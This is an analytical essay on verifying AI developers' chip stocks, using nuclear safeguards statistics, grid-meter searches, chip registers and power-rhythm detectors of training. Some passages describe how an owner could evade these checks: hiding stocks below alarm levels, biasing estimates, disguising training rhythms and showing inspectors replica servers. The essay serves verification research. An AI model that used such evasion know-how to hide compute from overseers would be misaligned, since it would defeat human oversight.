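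Later disclosures could test some of Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for five leading developers, which include 90% intervals and predate Anthropic's October filing to go public. If Anthropic disclosed how many chips of each type it was using at the end of 2025, readers could check whether its capacity fell within Epoch AI's interval of 0.84 million to 1.72 million H100 equivalents. For OpenAI, a chip count would be more useful than a new power figure, because Epoch AI already used the company's power as an input and a chip count would test the conversion from power to computing capacity. Disclosures from all five developers would still provide fewer than five independent tests, because the estimates share assumptions about deployment lags and the power that Nvidia's servers need.

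## The smallest hidden quantity an estimate could reveal

Comparing a developer's disclosure with an outsider's estimate can test either one. If a developer declares how many chips it has, a verifier can raise an alarm when an independent estimate is much higher. Because the estimate has errors, the verifier will sometimes flag an honest developer and miss a dishonest one. The larger those errors are, the more chips a developer could hide.

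### From standard errors to hidden chips

Let s be the standard error of the estimate, which measures its typical error, and let the gap be the estimate minus the declared stock. For an honest developer, the gap averages zero and, if the errors follow a normal distribution, exceeds 1.645 × s only 5% of the time. A verifier who accepts a 5% false alarm rate therefore sets the alarm at 1.645 × s.

Now suppose the developer hides a quantity h. The gap averages h instead of zero, with the same scatter. For it to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, its average must lie another 1.645 × s above that level:

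h = 1.645 × s + 1.645 × s = 3.29 × s

A verifier who accepts only 1% false alarms needs a hidden quantity of 3.97 × s for the same 95% chance of detection.

Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100e. Its 90% interval implies a standard error of about 17%, or 296,000 H100e. The alarm level is then 487,000 H100e, and the smallest hidden quantity the verifier could reliably detect is 973,000 H100e.

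| Hidden quantity (H100e) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 296,000 | 26% |
| 487,000 | 50% |
| 973,000 | 95% |

The round figure of 1 million is slightly too simple, because the errors are percentages. In a calculation that uses logarithms, the verifier raises the alarm when the estimate is 1.32 times the declared stock, and has a 95% chance of raising it when the true stock is 1.75 times the declared stock. A company with 1.74 million H100e could therefore declare about 1 million and hide 745,000, while a company that declared 1.74 million could be hiding 1.3 million.

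Dividing the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval by the bottom also gives the factor of 1.75. The detection limit and the interval both span 3.29 standard errors, so the same division gives a rough detection limit for any estimate published with a 90% interval.

A developer could break a rule on training with far fewer than a million chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 19,800 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, in 740 days. That assumes 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak, which is optimistic compared with published measurements. At 20%, the run would need about 40,000 chips to finish in the same time. At 40%, a hidden stock of 973,000 H100e could do the same work in 15 days.

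Parshall chose about two years because someone who waited for better hardware and methods would overtake a longer run, even under a treaty that slowed progress. At today's faster pace, the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months, and doing the same computation in that time would take roughly 107,000 H100s. That is only a ninth of the smallest hidden quantity the verifier could reliably detect. To detect 20,000 hidden chips with the same reliability, the verifier would need a standard error of about 6,000 H100e, or 0.35% of the stock.

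Hidden compute is harder to detect when the estimate starts from the world total. With an illustrative standard error of 5% on a stock of 20 million H100e, the detection limit is 3.3 million, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute China uses. With a 1% error, the limit would be about 660,000, equal to Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

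False alarms would also be common. If five developers faced the test each year and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be 23%. If one developer in 50 were hiding a million H100e, an alarm would be correct only about 28% of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation or an inspection, but is much too weak to prove a violation.

### Questions that tolerate the error

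Estimates with errors this large can still be used to answer questions about national totals. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for China is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, but even the top is well below half of the world's compute.

Growth rates can be more accurate than the totals used to calculate them. Suppose the 17% error combines a 15% error that stays the same every year with an 8% error that varies independently from year to year. The constant part cancels when the verifier divides one year's estimate by another's. Over three years, the remaining error is about 11% in total growth, or less than 4% a year. Drift in the conversion factor doesn't cancel, so it would still distort the growth rate.

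A verifier could also catch a gross misstatement. If OpenAI had declared 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, the estimate of 1.74 million would have been more than seven standard errors above that figure on a logarithmic scale. Random error could not plausibly explain such a gap, although a mistake in the method might.

The same estimate is nearly useless for finding a single training run. The 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B would be less than 1% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's, and hiding that many would hardly change the chance of an alarm. A small undeclared site may also be missing from the evidence altogether. The estimate for OpenAI starts from the power figure the company published, so it could not reveal a site the company had left out.

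### Material that nuclear inspectors can't account for

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with much better access. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For each part of a plant, it examines the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

At a plant that handles powders and liquids, MUF is rarely zero even when nothing is missing, because each term has a measurement error. Inspectors combine those errors into a standard error for MUF and investigate when MUF is too large to be measurement error alone. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm low, for example at 1%.

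The equation also works for chips. Suppose a country starts the year with 2 million H100e, receives 1 million, retires 100,000 and has 2.7 million at the end, which leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. If the standard errors are 1% for the two inventories, 10% for deliveries and 20% for retirements, the combined standard error is about 107,000 and the detection limit is 353,000. Nearly all of the combined error comes from deliveries. Reducing the delivery error to 2% would lower the limit to about 144,000, so a verifier who already has good inventories should seek suppliers' records next.

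Inspectors judge a shortfall against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Measurement errors can easily exceed these amounts. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a formula that the agency once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

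smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × plutonium processed between inventories

This is the same rule as for hidden chips, with the same 5% and 95%. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied it to the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, Japan. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, the detection limit was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. According to Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the agency had dropped this standard from its criteria by 1991. He suggests that the change may have served to hide how poor the detection limits were.

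If 20,000 H100s are the significant quantity for chips, the detection limit for OpenAI's fleet is about 49 significant quantities. The relative error is 17 times larger than at Rokkasho, but the detection limit in significant quantities is only somewhat higher, because 20,000 chips are about 1% of the fleet, while Rokkasho's significant quantity of 8 kilograms was about 0.1% of the plutonium passing through the plant each year.

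Large discrepancies have occurred in practice, and they take a long time to resolve. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994, according to Lyman. Much of it was probably powder stuck to the equipment, but instruments could measure that powder only to within about 15%, so inspectors couldn't rule out a diversion of 8 kilograms. The operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and more than two years later announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kilograms.

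Sometimes the cause is an accident, as at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, where a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. The first sign of the leak appeared in the material accounts, but only about eight months after it began.

Even an owner that wants an accurate count of its own material can have trouble getting one. In 1996, the U.S. Department of Energy published an account of the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium that the US government had produced or acquired since 1944. It included an "inventory difference", the American term for material unaccounted for, of 2.8 tonnes, which is 2.5% of the total and equals 350 significant quantities. *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, from the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of the weapons program, argues that later data on waste raise the estimate of total production by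 0.4 to 3 tonnes. It also notes gaps in the records for the first 25 years. A developer's chip records are presumably much better than the plutonium records, but an outsider's estimate depends on far more assumptions than the department's did.

### Estimating Soviet plutonium from the air

During the Cold War, outsiders had no Soviet plutonium accounts to check, so they used an indicator. Krypton-85 is a radioactive gas that forms when uranium atoms split. Most of it stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts the plutonium, and then it usually escapes. It hardly reacts with anything and spreads almost evenly through the atmosphere, so researchers in West Germany could measure it without entering the Soviet Union. The estimate by von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1985), in *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons*, was a subtraction:

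Soviet releases = world releases − releases from weapon tests − releases from reprocessing elsewhere

The remaining krypton released through 1984 was about as much as the US had released. Von Hippel and colleagues concluded that the US and Soviet stocks of weapon plutonium were roughly comparable, and that the US had about 100 tonnes. They assumed that most of the Soviet krypton came from reactors that made plutonium for weapons, as it did in the United States.

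Subtraction magnifies relative errors. If world releases of krypton-85 were 100 units and known sources accounted for 70, a 5% error in that 70 would be 3.5 units, or 12% of the remaining 30. The same happens when an analyst subtracts declared chips from world sales to estimate the undeclared ones. The krypton method has also become less sensitive as civilian plants have released more of the gas. *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* concludes that today's background makes small and medium rates of plutonium separation hard to detect.

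Krypton-85's great advantage over megawatts or dollars is a steady conversion factor. It has a half-life of about 11 years, so analysts can correct old measurements for decay. A reactor also makes about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium-235 that it splits, according to von Hippel and colleagues. The ratio depends on the reactor and on how long the fuel stays inside, but the physics is the same in every country and doesn't change over time. Compute per megawatt, by contrast, rises as new chips are released. If it grows 25% a year, it rises about 12-fold in 11 years, and if it grows 35%, it rises 27-fold. Both rates are reasonable for a large fleet, so an analyst without a newer reference measurement would be uncertain by a factor of 2.3 from this cause alone.

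von Hippel and colleagues also faced the question of how small a violation a verifier needs to detect. They proposed to call verification of a ban on new production adequate if it could reveal, within a few years, secret production that would increase a superpower's stock by more than 1% a year. That was about one tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities, and they accepted that smaller violations could still supply hundreds of warheads a year. Their argument was that hundreds more would hardly matter to a country that already had a huge arsenal, so neither side would risk getting caught for them. They added that small violations would become more important once stockpiles had shrunk.

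If an AI agreement let every developer keep its existing fleet, hiding 20,000 extra H100s would add about 1% to OpenAI's fleet and would probably not be worth the risk. If the agreement banned large training runs, the same chips might be enough for the largest run in the world. A method that can only detect a million or more hidden chips could therefore be tolerable for enforcing a cap on total capacity but useless for enforcing a ban on large training runs.

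### When the owner can influence the evidence

All these limits assume random errors, which averaging can reduce. Averaging four independent estimates would halve OpenAI's detection limit to about 490,000 H100e, but it would not reduce any bias that the owner had introduced into all four.

An owner can exploit random error without falsifying anything. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the operator removes material and leaves the shortfall in the accounts, hoping inspectors will blame measurement error. Another method is to leave the missing material on the books, so that the accounts balance and only an inspector's own measurements can reveal the loss. A developer that knew the alarm level could use the first method by keeping its hidden stock small. With 296,000 hidden H100e, it would have a 74% chance of going undetected by the test.

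Whether it would take that chance depends on the stakes. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections: a rational owner cheats only if

chance of getting caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the penalty for cheating is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it, and the verifier has that chance when about 290,000 H100e are hidden. If the gain is nine times the penalty, deterrence requires a 90% chance, which the verifier reaches only at about 870,000 H100e. The 95% in the standard rule is a convention, and even that might not deter a developer or state that expected a decisive advantage from AI.

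Influencing the estimate itself is worse, because a bias adds to the detection limit:

smallest detectable quantity = 3.29 × s + amount by which the owner lowers the estimate

Making a fleet of 1.74 million look 10% smaller would raise the smallest hidden quantity an estimate could reveal from 973,000 to about 1.15 million. The verifier wouldn't know that this limit had changed.

A bias that grows slowly is especially hard to recognize. Suppose a fleet's compute per megawatt rises 1.33-fold a year, but the verifier assumes 1.2-fold based on the owner's records. After three years, the estimate is 27% too low. A rate of 1.2 wouldn't look suspicious, since a company that kept its old chips or bought less efficient ones could have that rate without hiding anything. The estimate would match the declaration, and the verifier might take that as confirmation.

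Records from a chip maker, landlord or electric utility should expose such a bias fairly well when the owner is a company, because it would have to persuade several other firms to lie. The records work less well when the owner is a state that can give orders to all of those firms.

### Tracking chips or finding sites

If estimates of the total can't reveal a small hidden stock, a verifier has to look for the chips or for the buildings that contain them. Scher and Thiergart favor looking for the chips, partly because small sites don't stand out. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to the demand of 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts. Many ordinary facilities could therefore house such a cluster.

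They also argue that searching for data centers would send inspectors to the wrong places. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data center power served purposes other than AI, and some sites ran classified government networks that no state would willingly open to inspectors. But chips come from a narrow supply chain, in which Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that a verifier would need to watch.

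The nuclear rules provide another argument for tracking chips. Inspectors have to measure the plutonium in a reprocessing plant because it is a bulk material, but they can count sealed containers and fuel assemblies one by one. For such items, the IAEA expects MUF to be exactly zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips can also be counted one by one, so a verifier with a reliable register of serial numbers doesn't need a conversion factor, and the 3.29 standard errors don't apply.

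Inspectors wouldn't even have to check every chip. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items on the register, D is the number missing and β is the acceptable chance of finding none of them. For a register of 1.74 million H100s with 20,000 missing, and β of 5%, the answer is 261. Inspectors would have to choose those 261 at random and be able to tell a real chip from a dummy. Even so, a few hundred checks could reveal a loss that the statistical estimate would almost certainly miss.

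Sampling a register can't reveal a chip that was never on it, so smuggling is the main weakness of tracking. A state with its own chip factories, such as China, would also have to let verifiers monitor them. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centers as well. They think focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the owner is a company and less able to hide them than a state.

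Other researchers put more weight on combining methods. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, five of which don't need the suspected state's permission: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. They warn that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations, which is consistent with the million-chip limit.

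In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly think that a state acting alone can learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in compute and power, but not reliably what the rival computes. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, even a perfect list of large data centers would be incomplete evidence, so they rely on cooperation through verification hardware inside data centers of all sizes and a jointly checked facility for analyzing confidential data. They judge that states can't verify rules on data center computing today but could after a few years of serious work.

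Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that a verifier could lose one and still detect a violation: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance on its own. The layers that rely on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

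If five methods each had a 50% chance of revealing a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would reveal it 97% of the time. But independence is doubtful, particularly when one government controls the customs office, the banks and the power grid. Using more methods also produces more false alarms, so a verifier who acted on any single alarm would need a stricter threshold for each method. Still, a large secret AI project would have to hide its purchases, power use, cooling and staff all at once, possibly for years. Von Hippel and colleagues made the same point about secret plutonium production, where the discovery of one suspicious facility would threaten the whole enterprise.

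The case for tracking is strongest for chips that haven't been made yet, because a verifier can register them at the factory. For chips already sold, missing 0.1% of the world's 20 million H100e in the first count would leave 20,000 H100e unregistered.

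## Meters and inspections as a check on the estimates

An inspector who counts the chips behind a trusted meter can measure the conversion factor instead of assuming it. If a site has 200 MW of IT power and contains 190,000 H100e, its factor is 950 H100e per megawatt. The verifier can use that factor as an anchor without waiting for the company to publish one.

After a count at one site, a verifier must still establish what Parshall calls completeness and correctness. Completeness means that the owner has declared every chip that could train a model. Correctness means that the declared chips do only the work the owner says they do. The two need different evidence. Baker and colleagues divide the problem in much the same way.

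### What one chip count adds

Suppose a company declares five data centers, each with 200 MW of IT power that the verifier can confirm. Before any inspection, the verifier's best guess is 900 H100e per megawatt, or 900,000 H100e in total. That guess might have a standard error of 15% that affects all five sites equally, perhaps because the allowance for network equipment is wrong, and another of 8% that varies independently from site to site with the chip mix. Averaging over five sites reduces the second error to 3.6%, so the combined standard error is 15.4%.

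Inspectors then count 190,000 H100e at one site, which is 5.6% more per megawatt than the guess. Some of the difference is probably peculiar to that site, so the verifier should apply only part of it to the other four:

share applied = 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.08²) = 78%

That raises the estimate for the other sites to 939 H100e per megawatt and cuts the shared error from 15% to about 7%. The table also shows the effect of a second count with the same result. The table's last column uses the rule of 3.29 standard errors.

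| Sites counted | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Smallest hidden stock the verifier could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900,000 | 698,000–1.16 million | 457,000 |
| One | 941,000 | 847,000–1.05 million | 200,000 |
| Two | 946,000 | 884,000–1.02 million | 131,000 |

One count narrows the interval by more than half. About 20,000 H100s could carry out a very large training run in two years, but even after two counts, the smallest stock the verifier could detect is more than six times that size. To find a stock of about 20,000, inspectors would have to count the chips at every site.

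The inspectors must also choose the site themselves, because a company that wanted a low estimate would show them its least efficient building. Their measurement of compute per megawatt becomes less reliable as new chips arrive. If compute per megawatt grows between 25% and 35% a year, the figure is uncertain by about 8% a year later, unless the verifier knows which chips have arrived since the inspection.

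*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such a count would work. The owner sends an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks in advance. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory. If the site's 190,000 H100e were GB200s, it would have about 75,000 chips. By the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use, about 60 checks would give a 95% chance of catching an inventory in which 5% of the chips were missing from the building. Inspectors also have to compare the racks with the map to find chips that the inventory leaves out.

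An owner can deceive inspectors with fake equipment. In the Supermicro smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

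### Searching the grid for undeclared chips

Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about. Parshall studies whether a utility's data could reveal unknown sites, including clusters as small as 16 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave clusters up to that size unregistered. Parshall uses readings from individual customers' meters and from the feeder lines that supply a neighborhood, rather than regional electricity totals.

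In practice an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, so 16 of them draw 16 kW. Cooling adds about 60%, which brings the load at the meter to roughly 26 kW. That is about as much as 20 American households use, so Parshall considers a hidden cluster in a home very unlikely. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged only 3.8 kW when it looked for illegal cannabis farms.

Businesses are harder to rule out, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. What makes AI chips stand out is that they run around the clock. Utilities measure steadiness with the load factor:

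load factor = average load / peak load

Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains continuously has one close to 1. Parshall checked 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, and only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. With so few buildings at that level, a verifier could visit all of them.

Utilities can also look for power that no meter records. The power entering a feeder line must equal the power its customers use, apart from small losses, so

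unmetered load = power entering the line − sum of customers' meters − losses

This method, called energy balancing, has worked on a large scale. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility, BC Hydro, balanced readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the theft and eventually reduced it by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites existed at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, about as much power as 16 H100s.

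The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. The growers bypassed their meters, which left a gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity metered. A secret AI project that paid its electricity bill would leave no such gap, so the verifier would have to rely on the project's steady load to detect it.

#### How many inspections

Neither method works well if the chips share a meter with a much larger business, because they then add little to its legitimate load. Parshall proposes random inspections. If the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, about 235,000 US sites could conceal a 16-chip cluster. The table shows how many visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. In the worst case, small clusters can also be hidden within much larger hosts.

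| Secret training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs take fewer inspections to detect because they use more clusters, and finding any one cluster exposes the project. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A program of that size could easily look for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. It would be barely large enough for runs of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and in the worst case too small.

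Parshall discloses that AI wrote the appendices and most of the footnotes, which is a reason to check the numbers. The nuclear sampling formula gives results within 1% of the middle column when the register has 235,000 sites and the hidden clusters are treated as the missing items. This match doesn't confirm the 235,000 figure, which depends on data about American buildings and on the assumption that a host would have to be five times as large.

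Parshall also assumes that inspectors recognize a cluster whenever they visit one. If they missed half, detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 5,300 inspections a year instead of 2,649. But Parshall's assumed utilisation of 40% is optimistic, and halving it would double the number of clusters the project needs, which would bring the inspections back down to roughly 2,700 a year.

Newer chips would make the search harder. Based on their rated power, GB200s with the computing power of 16 H100s would draw only about 15 kW, including cooling, though they need liquid cooling that few ordinary buildings have.

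The method's most serious limit is its need for honest grid data. A government can expect such data when it is looking for a private company on its own territory, but not when it is checking a treaty partner that controls the utilities. Parshall also excludes power generated off the grid and does not settle how privacy law would affect access to meter data.

### Recognizing training from its rhythm

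At a declared site, the verifier knows where the chips are but not what they are used for. If the owner says they only serve users, a power meter can help check that claim. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Generating text for users does not produce this pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

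Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm that works from a single meter for the whole facility. The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses it. Their program splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame. It then searches for the path across the frames with the highest score:

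score = average of [ln(strength at the path's frequency / median strength) − jump since the last frame]

Jumps are measured in steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. A real rhythm scores well because the path can follow it with small jumps, whereas with random fluctuations the path must either make larger jumps or follow weak frequencies. In one example, simulated text generation scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

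At a 1% false-alarm rate, the program detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. With only slight drift, a fixed-frequency test's detection rate fell from 98% to 59%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Most commercial smart meters in the United States record every 15 minutes or every hour, which is enough for Parshall's search but too infrequent for this method, so the verifier would have to install its own meter.

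A 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. For longer periods, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from all the windows and hold the overall false alarm rate to 0.1%.

The study also tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the combined test still caught at least 87% of runs. Watching for longer would catch few of the rest. In small training experiments, the operator needed 93% more compute to get the same result with the disguise.

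All these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers devised the text-generation part and haven't compared it with readings from a real facility. If real text generation is more regular than they assumed, honest sites will set off more false alarms. Some legitimate work is also regular, such as running a model through a large batch of test questions, and a chip's own power controls can produce a slow oscillation. Detection rates on a real cluster could be much lower or higher.

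### What a meter still leaves unknown

Even a perfect detector shows only that training is going on. To compare the training with a threshold in FLOP, the verifier still needs to know how many operations the chips perform per joule, which the owner largely controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an Nvidia A100 used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Chips like these drawing 100 MW for a day would use 8.6 × 10^12 joules.

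| What the verifier knows | Energy per operation | Operations in the day |
|---|---|---|
| Energy only | 0.786–19.5 picojoules | 4.4 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Energy, and that the work used 16-bit numbers | 1.10–2.19 picojoules | 3.9 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^24 |

Knowing the number format reduces the uncertainty from a factor of 25 to a factor of 2, about the same as the uncertainty in an outsider's estimate of utilisation.

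That range assumes the owner isn't trying to deceive anyone. For an owner who is, the researchers calculated that a verifier with a perfect meter and a confirmed number format could still miss hidden work equal to at least 41%, and possibly as much as 116%, of what the machine could do at full speed in that format. A series of further checks and assumptions lowered the upper limit to 5.9%. One of those checks, rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware, helps only if the verifier can also observe the chips' clock speed, and no method for observing it is ready to use.

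These results cover single chips of one older model, and nobody has extended them to a whole facility. If the 5.9% applied to a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, it would still leave room for the work of about 103,000 H100e.

A ban on any large training run at a site is therefore much easier to check with a power meter than a cap on training compute. A training rhythm in the power readings is evidence that the ban was violated, but a cap allows some training, so the verifier has to work out how much took place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that power readings at a site's perimeter give only "some clues" and proposes adding tamper-proof cameras, features built into the chips and on-site inspectors.

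### Who has this access now

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that contains the newest commitments to outside scrutiny in the United States. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

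None of the listed commitments involves a power meter or a chip count. An auditor reviewing safety controls might see records of training runs, but the commitments don't require a company to show them or the auditor to report them to anyone outside. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding version could include access to chip inventories, though no published plan seems to propose it.

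Export controls come closer to providing such a check. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs a program for approved data centers, called Data Center Validated End Users, whose members must keep chip inventories and report to the agency twice a year. These reports could supply anchors like those in the worked example, but they go to BIS and cover only members of the program. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending inventory requirements to other owners of exported chips. Because BIS has too few staff, they would also let accredited private auditors carry out inspections, but no system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

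Congress is considering a more automatic check. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. This would help show that registered chips are where their owners say they are, but only once the chips are installed and connected to a network.
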